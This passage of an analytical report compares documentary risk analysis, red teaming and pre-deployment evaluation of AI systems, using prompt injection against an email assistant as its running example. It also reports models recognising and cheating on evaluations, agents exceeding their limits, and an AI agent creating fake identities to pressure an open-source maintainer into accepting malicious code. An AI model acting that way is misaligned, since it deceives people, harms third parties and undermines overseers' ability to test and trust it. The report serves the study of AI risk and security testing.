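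CORTEX bases its likelihood score, from 0 to 5, mainly on how a group of weaknesses ranks by number of reported incidents. This is a drawback for preventive analysis, because a weakness that nobody has exploited yet gets a low score even if it would be easy to exploit, and a failure that journalists often cover may get a high one. Incident counts are more useful as evidence that a class of weakness has already caused harm. They are not enough to establish how often it will do so, because nobody knows how many systems were at risk or how many incidents went unreported.

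### What the public catalogues hold

An analyst who finds a weakness can check whether a public catalogue already describes it. The main catalogues record different things, so one problem with the email assistant could appear in several of them.

| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique for attacking AI systems | Planting instructions in text that a model will read |
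| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A way in which AI systems fail, with or without an attacker | Revealing personal information in a summary |
| Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | A specific vulnerability in a specific product | A fault in one release of the assistant |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | A type of weakness that recurs across products | Failing to separate outside text from instructions |

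ATLAS, from the American nonprofit MITRE, describes attacks stage by stage. This is convenient for planning defences, but it leaves out much of what can go wrong without an attacker. Muhammad and colleagues matched all 29 of their groups to an AVID entry, but only 12 to an ATLAS technique. The other 17 include demographic bias and models that lose accuracy as conditions change. These matches need checking before use, because the same AVID number appears beside both poisoned training data and that loss of accuracy.

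*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) also found gaps in ATLAS. In their assessment, ATLAS does not cover harmful content or systems that combine several agents and tools, and it only partly covers the supply chain. They compared it with Cisco's own framework, which they gave full marks in all seven categories. Cisco is a technology vendor judging its own work, so the comparison is more useful as a list of things to check than as a ranking.

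Cisco's catalogue divides attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The level below these consists of procedures, the specific instructions and tools that attackers use. Chang and colleagues do not try to list every procedure, because there are too many and they change too quickly. A record can therefore be useful to defenders without containing a working attack.

CVE and CWE come from ordinary software security and now cover some weaknesses of AI systems. CWE has an entry for prompt injection, and flaws in AI products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, have received CVE numbers. A CVE record works best when a fault affects particular versions of a product and a later version fixes it. The format therefore suits the code around a model quite well but fits structural vulnerabilities poorly, since many products may share the weakness and every version may have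 it.

Security teams often rank CVE entries with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores severity from 0 to 10. Khlaaf criticises such scoring systems for producing subjective scores and for rating individual vulnerabilities without modelling the threats to a whole design. An AI system that harms people while working as intended may have no vulnerability to score.

### An entry in detail

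CORTEX's entry for prompt injection shows what a catalogue can establish about a weakness without an attack. Muhammad and colleagues score prompt injection for a public, general-purpose AI system, such as a summariser or writing tool, so the entry fits the email assistant fairly well.

| Field | What the entry records | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Affected part | Inputs and data | Whether a particular product is vulnerable |
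| Cause | Manipulation of the text that a model receives | Why the model follows that text |
| Evidence | 42 reported incidents | How often attacks happen or succeed |
| Conditions | More technical exposure and more sensitive uses raise the risk | How much access an attacker needs |
| Consequence | A score of 0.756, in the "High" tier | Who would be harmed, and how badly |
| Mitigations | Filtering prompts, isolating outputs, fixing input checks and educating users | How well any of these work |

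The score looks precise, but most of it has little to do with prompt injection. CORTEX first converts likelihood (L) and impact (I), both on a scale from 0 to 1, into a severity value:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I)

Prompt injection is among the most frequently reported groups, so its likelihood is 1. The published score implies an impact of 0.8, which gives a severity of about 0.91. CORTEX multiplies this by 0.35 and then adds weighted ratings for the setting, the level of regulation, technical exposure, public access and the risk left after safeguards. In the published demonstration, these ratings are the same for every group and add 0.4375. More than half of the score for prompt injection therefore doesn't depend on its likelihood or impact. With these settings, no group could score above 0.77, which is below the 0.85 needed for the "Critical" tier.

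The curve also flattens towards the top, so serious risks get similar severity values, although Muhammad and colleagues want combinations of high likelihood and high impact to stand out. Raising L × I from 0 to 0.5 increases the severity value by 0.78, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.17.

Muhammad and colleagues test the score by varying its inputs at random and recalculating it 1,000 times. Half of the results for prompt injection are below 0.755 and 90% are below 0.771. This narrow range is not strong evidence that the score is accurate, because the simulation moves likelihood and impact by no more than 10% from the values they chose. The simulation would not reveal the error if the real likelihood were a tenth of their estimate.

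The mitigations call for similar caution, because David C's explanation of prompt injection gives good reasons to doubt that filters or input checks will remove it. A company could reasonably use the entry to decide that prompt injection deserves attention, but it would need to know about its own product's permissions and users to decide whether to let the assistant send mail.

### Objections to documentary methods

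#### Methods designed for hardware

Khlaaf objects to applying two older methods to AI. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through the parts of a machine and work out how each could fail. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods work well for hardware because its parts fail at random, for instance when radiation damages a component, and engineers have measured how often such failures happen.

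Software failures come from design errors and recur whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf argues that measuring random failures cannot uncover these errors, and that examining parts separately misses problems that arise only when the parts interact. Machine-learning models make both difficulties worse because they are larger, more complex and less predictable than conventional software.

The objection is sound but does not apply to every method described here. Khlaaf recommends methods that examine the whole system, and names STPA as one way to study how its parts interact. Wisakanto and colleagues use fault trees, but concede that these can be insufficient for AI because nobody can divide a model into parts with known failure rates. They use the trees to reason backwards from a harm, and ask assessors to estimate the probabilities. This avoids the false assumption that models fail at random,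 but makes the result depend much more on the assessors.

Khlaaf also recommends that, before assessing a system, analysts define the conditions in which it is supposed to work. Developers of self-driving cars already do this, since a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. For the same reason, Doshi and colleagues concentrate on agents with a single task, for which a company can write precise safety requirements.

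#### Attacks that work only on paper

A documented weakness may be of little use to a real attacker. A RAND study in 2022 found that many published attacks on military AI were infeasible in real operations. An analyst who collects attacks from research papers without checking what they require could fill a report with attacks that pose little danger, and the company might spend its budget defending against them instead of more serious ones.

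This is a good reason to record an attacker's requirements alongside the weakness. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' method does part of this, because it includes the minimum capability each attack needs. An attack that requires arbitrary changes to a guarded training dataset should worry the email assistant's maker less than one that requires only a contribution to the model's input. The assistant is easy to attack in the second way, because anyone who knows the user's address can contribute to its input. Analysts still have to judge feasibility for each product, and a diagram may not be enough for that.

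#### Likelihoods that are guesses

Estimates of likelihood often rest on expert judgement, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge problems with this. People find it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities. The examples in the spreadsheet may anchor assessors' thinking, and different teams may reach different results. There is also no record to check the estimate against if the event has never happened.

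The argument for rough estimates is that an approximate answer to an important question is more useful than a precise answer to a minor one. Broad bands avoid some false precision. Assessors estimate independently, write down their reasons, and compare those reasons if their estimates differ widely. If they still disagree, the team keeps the highest well-justified estimate. Mylius accepts less quantification and argues that qualitative judgement may be the best option when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe.

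These are good reasons to make estimates, but not evidence that the estimates are accurate. Experts who reviewed the spreadsheet suggested training assessors with calibration exercises first. Wisakanto and colleagues also propose comparing predictions with later evidence, which they list as future work. Until someone does so, the written reasons are probably more useful than the risk level, because a reader can check a stated assumption much more easily than a number from 0 to 9.

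## How it differs from red teaming and pre-deployment evaluation

Documents can show that the email assistant mixes strangers' text with its user's requests, but someone has to run the assistant to learn how often its model will obey a stranger. Developers mainly use two kinds of testing. In red teaming, people or programs act as the system's adversary. Pre-deployment evaluation measures a model's capabilities and safeguards to inform the release decision.

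Red teaming is a method, while pre-deployment evaluation is defined by its timing and purpose, so one exercise can be both. For example, a company does both when it pays people to attack its model a month before launch and might delay the launch because of what they find. But red teams also attack products that have been on sale for years, and a pre-deployment evaluation may consist of a few thousand exam questions with no adversary.

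### What people mean by red teaming

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) traces red teaming back hundreds of years to warfare and religion, and the term itself to the US military of the 1960s, which used a "red team" to model the Soviet Union. In computer security, the term came to mean modelling an adversary and mapping a system's weaknesses from that adversary's point of view, while "penetration testing" meant trying to find a way in. An analyst could do much of the mapping without running the system, so this older sense of red teaming overlaps with documentary analysis. In AI, red teaming nearly always involves running the system.

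A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues found this definition strikingly vague for a term that the order used eight times. The definition did not specify which flaws testers should look for, who should take part, or what should happen to the findings.

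*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more practical scheme, used by Microsoft's red team. It describes each test by the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. In one example, the system is an assistant that summarises email, and the actor is a scammer who hides instructions in a message. The weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data, and the impact depends on what happens after the user clicks a malicious link in the summary. An analyst could fill in most of this from documents, but only a test can establish that the attack works on a particular assistant.

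The actor in Microsoft's scheme may also be an ordinary user with no bad intentions. In one exercise, testers looked for gender bias in an image generator by describing office scenes without specifying anyone's gender. They submitted each description 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues stretch the word "adversary" by including such cases, but with good reason, since harmful content that a user triggers by accident is probably worse than the same content produced for someone who worked to get it.

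Pre-deployment evaluations often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they can measure only harms that someone has already defined. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but it can uncover harms that nobody had thought to measure. Researchers may later build benchmarks for these harms.

### How the three methods compare

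| | Documentary analysis | Red teaming | Pre-deployment evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of study | Usually a class of systems that share a design | One system in one configuration | One model or system before release |
| Evidence | Designs, published studies and past incidents | Failures that testers produced and recorded | Scores and observations under set conditions |
| Access needed | Documents | At least the ability to send inputs | The unreleased model, sometimes without its safeguards |
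| Meaning of a negative result | The analyst found no weakness in those documents | The team found no failure with its time and methods | The model did not fail, or stayed below a threshold, in those tests |

The documented weakness in the email assistant applies to every product that puts outside text and user requests into the same input, including products nobody has built yet. A test result applies much more narrowly. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could be used as a creative writing assistant or to summarise patients' medical records, and that a failure would have very different consequences in each case. So even a thorough test of the model leaves much unknown about a product built on it.

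Testing the parts of a product separately can also mislead a tester about the whole. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that components that are safe separately can be vulnerable in combination, and that a secure system can contain insecure components if it has the right controls. A model that resists most planted instructions may still be dangerous if it has unlimited access to a mailbox.

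A recorded failure is better evidence than an argument based on a system diagram, but it leaves much unknown. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that when testers find a prompt that produces harmful content, they may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would do the same. People may also disagree about whether the output was harmful. Ordinary security vulnerabilities are usually easier to reproduce and explain.

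Access varies even among red teams. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, most human testers sent requests to the model through an interface without seeing its internals, though some experts received versions without safeguards. Developers who used one language model to attack another usually needed full access to the target's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because they also retrained it. An outside analyst can begin with published designs and research, without access to the system itself.

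### What a clean test means

One recorded failure proves that the failure is possible, but tests that don't produce it can't rule it out, no matter how many are run. At best, they give an upper bound on how often it happens.

Suppose the assistant's maker runs it on 1,000 messages, chosen independently and at random from the kind it will receive in use, and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

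(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The bound is therefore about 0.3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a million uses would lead to about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 3,000 failures at the usual confidence level. If the true rate were 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses, the assistant would still have a 37% chance of passing the test with no failures.

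Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. That may be feasible if each trial is a short message, but not if each one takes an agent several hours.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers wrote 20 messages and ran each one 50 times, they would have 1,000 results but only 20 samples of what people might write. With no failures, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages that reliably cause a failure would be about 14%. Repeating a message shows how consistently the model handles it, but provides little information about messages the testers did not write.

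#### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The calculation is valid only if future inputs resemble the test inputs, and attackers deliberately choose inputs that don't. Suppose one in ten million possible messages always makes the assistant forward private mail. A random test of 1,000 messages has a one-in-10,000 chance of including such a message. The average failure rate is far below the 0.3% bound, but an attacker who finds such a message can send it to every customer, and it will work on all of them.

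According to theoretical work cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, for any output that a language model has some chance of producing, some long enough prompt will elicit it. The effort needed to find that prompt is therefore the user's protection, and a random sample of ordinary email does not measure that effort. Attackers can also learn from each failed attempt and change the next one, so their attempts are not independent trials.

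A red team searches for dangerous messages as an attacker would, so it is more likely than random sampling to find one. If it finds nothing, though, nobody can estimate a failure rate from that result, because the team's attempts are not a random sample. The company learns only that these people found nothing with the methods and time they used. How reassuring that is depends on how skilled they were compared with likely attackers.

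The 0.3% bound is still useful for failures that nobody is trying to cause. The company could reasonably apply it to how often the assistant puts a nonexistent meeting in a summary, if the test messages resemble its customers' mail.

### Criticisms of red teaming

#### Early exercises

Feffer and colleagues reviewed six public red-teaming exercises on the first wave of chatbots and their predecessors. The targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. One exercise was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

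The exercises may still have been useful, because developers can fix a problem instead of cancelling a release. In all six cases, red teaming also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes were adequate. Only three of the exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour, and there was no standard for reporting what had improved.

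Time limits influenced what testers found. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy. Harder attacks may have gone untested. In two of the exercises, red teaming continued for six or seven months before release. Failure counts from these exercises reflect the testers' incentives as well as the model's weaknesses, so the 38,961 attacks that one developer published don't reliably show where its model was weak.

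Feffer and colleagues also noticed that conflicts of interest may keep a company's own team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outside testers may be willing to recommend it but have no power to enforce it. They concluded that treating red teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", although they considered it worthwhile alongside other evaluations. Their six cases relied on what companies had chosen to disclose, and the models are now long out of date, but the distinction between finding a problem and having the power to act on it still matters.

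#### The comparison with cybersecurity

A 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues compares AI red teaming with the older practice in cybersecurity, drawing on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI team attacked an AI component, but none reported agreeing on the exercise with the system's owner beforehand or scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses. The cyber teams tested roughly the parts of the system that the AI teams left out, and none of them attacked an AI component.

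Sinha and colleagues mainly blame poor threat modelling. AI testers often fail to specify which attacker they are imitating, or ignore easier ways for that attacker to reach the same goal. A tester may show that a chatbot will produce some forbidden text without checking whether the attacker could have found it with a web search. Cyber red teams normally begin with the goals, resources and habits of particular attackers, and use them to decide which weaknesses to test first.

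Sinha and colleagues also criticise a lack of accountability between testers and the companies they test. Cyber teams agree on rules of engagement covering what they may attack, how they will report their findings and what legal protection they have. AI testers often lack such protection, and many skip the usual disclosure procedures. In one example of poor coordination, researchers reported a way of extracting training data to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

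Sinha and colleagues propose treating AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming. Some specialists prefer separate institutions, because they think that AI differs too much from ordinary software and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or the software around it. This is convincing for the email assistant, since the worst attacks would use both. It is less convincing for harms without an attacker, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to someone in distress, where the paper recommends bringing in psychologists and other specialists.

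Sinha and colleagues recommend that testers record an unpatchable AI vulnerability as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate instance, much like entries in the CWE and CVE catalogues. A red-team report in this form would be far more useful to a documentary analyst than a collection of successful prompts, because the class would remain relevant after the developer had blocked every prompt.

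#### Microsoft's experience

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Much academic research uses calculations that require full access to a model, which most commercial products do not give outsiders. Real attackers tend to write prompts by hand and combine them with weaknesses elsewhere in the product.

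Testers can save effort by first finding out what a model can do. If a small model cannot read text in an unusual encoding, for instance, there is little point in testing whether it will obey instructions written that way. Conversely, more capable models can be more vulnerable. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed users' instructions better, which made them more helpful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

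Microsoft's PyRIT tool generates and scores tests automatically. Running many tests helps account for the randomness of language models and gives some idea of how likely a failure is. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to choose the risks and judge difficult results, since a model that can recognise hate speech may be a poor judge of specialised medical advice.

Their last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than it is worth, and warn that a repair may introduce new risks. They expect developers to largely contain prompt injection without eliminating it, as happened with buffer overflows, an older software weakness. That forecast is for the whole industry, but how any one product fares will depend on what its maker lets the model do.

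### Limits of pre-deployment evaluation

Evaluators face some of the same problems as red teams, and they also have to work to a deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

#### Models that recognise tests

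A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which makes the results a poor guide to how it will behave with customers. Removing obvious clues is not always enough to hide a test. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described running an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, worked out the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

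In July the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model seem more capable than it is, and a model that behaves well when it recognises a test can seem safer than it is. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for both problems by assuming that the true result is a little worse than the score.

#### Short access

The two longest red-teaming exercises in Feffer and colleagues' review lasted months, and the current US framework for testing models before release gives the government 30 days. But users and attackers can keep experimenting for as long as a model is available.

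Computing power matters as well as time. Standard evaluations limit how much computing power an agent may use on a task. AISI found that raising those limits changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve, and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. A low limit keeps evaluations affordable and comparable, but a determined attacker may spend more than the evaluator did.

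#### The gap between tests and use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between what pre-release assessments measure and how useful or risky a system turns out to be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists the causes that the report discusses: overly narrow tests, test material that leaked into the training data, and differences between test conditions and real use. Leaked test material can inflate a model's score because the model may have learned the answers.

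*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats. It also examined scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work on a task in steps. Testing a model without scaffolding misrepresents how safe it will be as an agent, and some models were about ten times as vulnerable as others to the addition of scaffolding. These results support the paper's recommendation to test every setup that developers and their customers intend to use, though that sounds expensive.

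Evaluators also have to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that when a model completes a task in a test, evaluators learn little from that alone about when it would attempt the task in use, or whether the product's permissions would let it cause any harm. The safeguards may never have been tested with those permissions. The email assistant's maker could be in this position if the model's developer had tested the model thoroughly, but never with access to a mailbox.

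An inconclusive evaluation can still lead to a sensible decision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Documenting a class of weakness could not have shown how capable those particular models were. The companies needed to measure that, and they were right to be cautious given the remaining uncertainty.

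### Government testing before release

The US and British governments both test models before release under formally voluntary arrangements. A White House executive order of 2 June 2026 established a 30-day window for reviewing "covered frontier models". The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or approval, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a guide for companies by the law firm Jenner & Block.

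Outsiders cannot check much of how the White House framework for testing AI models works. The law firm Paul, Weiss expected the government to classify the benchmarks that determine which models are covered, and perhaps never release them. Officials finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still asked in October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

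The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Its main evidence is that the government used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. The order may not require developers to take part, but those that saw this happen to a competitor have a strong reason to cooperate.

Britain's AISI tests models through voluntary agreements with their developers. AISI and its American counterpart jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in 2024. In July 2026, they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

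British access to new American models became uncertain in September 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before developers shared models with partners. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may share models early again, but a testing programme that depends on voluntary access can lose it quickly for reasons unrelated to the quality of its tests.

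### The UK test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from one of its testing systems. The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attempt a cyber security challenge, in 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, it had given them access to the open internet and switched off their developers' filters against cyber misuse.

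AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

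Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This is not a good estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also describes most of the actions as part of a single sustained line of activity.

AISI attributes the incident partly to its own test design. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its intended limits. But agents also exceeded the limits in runs with correct instructions. Testers had not told the agents not to use the internet this way, because they had not previously seen a clear need to. AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that the scenario was fictional, and described the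 evidence so far as mixed.

A test can also reach real systems by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during evaluations. A testing partner's environment was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic explains elsewhere that the instructions had described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and employees for an investigation. After the British incident, Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

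Documentary analysis avoids this danger because reading designs and reports doesn't involve running an agent that could interfere with a stranger's project. But it could hardly have established that Mythos 5 would invent people to pressure a maintainer. AISI had never seen such clear deception and autonomous action in the real world without specific prompting. The incident is a good reason to restrict live tests, and AISI has responded sensibly. It now requires a justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring during tests and advance limits on how far an agent's actions can reach.

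### Using documents and tests together

Analysts can tell testers where to look and learn from the results whether their analysis was right. One of Microsoft's case studies began with server-side request forgery (CWE-918), an old and well-documented class of weakness. It lets an attacker get a server to make requests that the attacker could not make directly.

Microsoft's team examined an AI video-processing service, paying particular attention to outdated components, and found that it used an old, vulnerable version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that an attacker could have used a malicious video to reach internal resources and gain greater privileges. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without access to the internal network.

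An analyst with a list of the service's components could have flagged the old version of FFmpeg without running anything. The test added evidence that an outsider could reach the weakness in this service. Updating FFmpeg removed a known fault, and isolating it should limit the damage from similar faults that nobody has found yet.

Tests can also correct a reasonable suspicion. Microsoft's red team tested the company's multilingual Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well, even though the models' post-training, which includes training to refuse harmful requests, was only in English. An analyst who knew only about the English post-training might have expected the models to be much less safe in other languages. After these tests, the analyst should narrow that warning to languages with less training data,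 for which Bullwinkel and colleagues say more research is needed.

A failure in one company's model can become a test for another's. In September 2026, two months after Mythos 5 targeted the open-source project, AISI reported on a new evaluation for unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain. The institute ran the tests in simulations this time, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

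## The case for documenting weaknesses first

Documentary analysis costs time, and it can leave behind a record that a thief could misuse or a lawyer could read out in court. The argument for doing it anyway goes roughly like this:

1. A weakness exists whether or not anyone writes it down.
2. Attackers are likely to find it on their own.
3. Defenders, buyers and regulators can act only on what they know.
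4. Acting before a product is in wide use costs less than acting afterwards.
5. Documenting weaknesses early therefore reduces the harm that people can expect from them.

The conclusion is about finding and recording a weakness. Publishing it is a separate decision, and the argument above does not settle it.

### Whether silence protects anyone

The email assistant's model receives strangers' text along with its user's requests from the day it goes on sale, and deleting the memo that mentions this would not change the product. Few people would dispute that, but people do disagree about whether keeping a weakness quiet makes it harder to exploit.

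Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued for this rule in 1883. The owner of a leaked key can replace it in minutes, but replacing a leaked design may mean replacing every machine that uses it. Security professionals therefore reject "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works, though they still keep passwords and keys secret.

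Military planners have the opposite instinct. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each side is right by asking how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases, shown here with an example of each.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a fact that everyone already knows | Open source: program code that outsiders check and correct |
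| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of a minefield | Information sharing: a warning to other companies about a new kind of attack |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden trap may catch the first people to reach it, but it is much less useful against attackers who can easily return and learn from every attempt. Swire's model has a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) describes the model as semi-mathematical because it uses only rankings of "high" and "low", not numbers.

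L is high for the email assistant because anyone can open an account and send it a thousand messages, so secrecy about the design would not protect it for long. A system that only one agency's staff can reach is closer to the minefield, so its owner has better reasons to keep quiet.

Swire also thinks that secrecy helps more often than open-source advocates admit. These advocates assume that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other users. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. For a structural vulnerability, the doubtful assumption is that disclosure improves the design, because a complete repair may not exist.

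Dave Aitel of the security firm Immunity objected to Swire's whole comparison with physical security. He pointed out that people generally notice if someone steals their chair but may not know that someone has hacked their computer. The criticism is fair, and it also strengthens the case for preventive analysis, because a company that cannot tell when it has been attacked cannot count on attacks to reveal its weaknesses.

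### How often two people find the same weakness

Keeping a weakness secret does little good if attackers would find it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this situation counterfactual possession in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Swire compares the question of whether attackers would find a weakness to the efficient capital markets hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors can find out. If people searched for software flaws that thoroughly, someone would already have found every flaw worth having. In 2017, two groups of researchers measured how close real searches come to this and got quite different answers.

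*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analyzes data on more than 200 exploits that a private group developed between 2002 and 2016. The exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public patch. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

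In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two independent parties reported the same flaw to the software's developers. They looked mainly at flaws of high or critical severity.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
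| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Android had 287 recorded flaws of this severity in 2016. At a rediscovery rate of 6%, other people would also have found about 17 of them, compared with about 63 at a rate of 21.9%.

#### Why the figures differ

Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that skilled people had chosen to exploit and keep secret, and checked how many later became public. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that somebody had reported. Many of those are easier to find, especially by fuzzing, which means feeding a program junk data until it crashes. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different techniques, so fewer outsiders find the same ones. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes rewarding people for finding flaws, also suggest that more people find the easier flaws.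 Its most severe category had a duplicate rate of 16.9%, compared with 28.1% for the next most severe.

Both datasets have problems. Ablon and Bogart had accurate dates for only about 127 exploits, all from one group. Herr and Schneier gave a yearly rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (2017), but Herr and colleagues had to correct that work because some of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automated testing tools or from one person reporting twice.

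Neither study could observe how often a hostile party finds a flaw and tells nobody, which is what matters most here. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) makes this point about the RAND data and adds that the figure could be too high for foreign intelligence agencies, which may search in quite different places. Herr and colleagues think their own rates are probably too low, because criminals rarely report what they find and nobody has much reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out.

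These figures don't support the claim that attackers are likely to find a typical software flaw within a single year. The claim is more plausible over a longer period, and structural vulnerabilities tend to last. If outsiders found 5.76% of the remaining weaknesses every year, they would have found about 26% after five years and 45% after ten. These are rough estimates because the rate probably isn't constant.

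#### What AI has changed

*SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, says the usual way of disclosing flaws assumes that discoveries are scarce and that a second person is unlikely to find the same flaw before it is fixed. Many maintainers of open-source software no longer believe this. Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within a few days of each other. In the same mailing-list discussion, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. Stenberg (2026), who maintains the data-transfer program curl, said in the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that curl receives duplicates because several people run the same tools.

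These are impressions from busy people, but there is also experimental evidence. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten small, cheap models to find 95 flaws that their company's AI had already discovered in eight software projects. The models received the source code and a list of files to examine, but no description of the flaws. The best model found 65 of the flaws in four attempts, and the ten together found 85. The list was a big hint because it always included the file with the flaw. A real attacker would have to search the whole project or guess where to look.

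Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a result that seems to contradict this. The security firm Echo gave three leading models the same three projects, without pointing them to known flaws. After filtering, the models' results contained 121 distinct potential issues. Only one issue appeared in all three models' results, while 20 appeared in two and 100 in just one.

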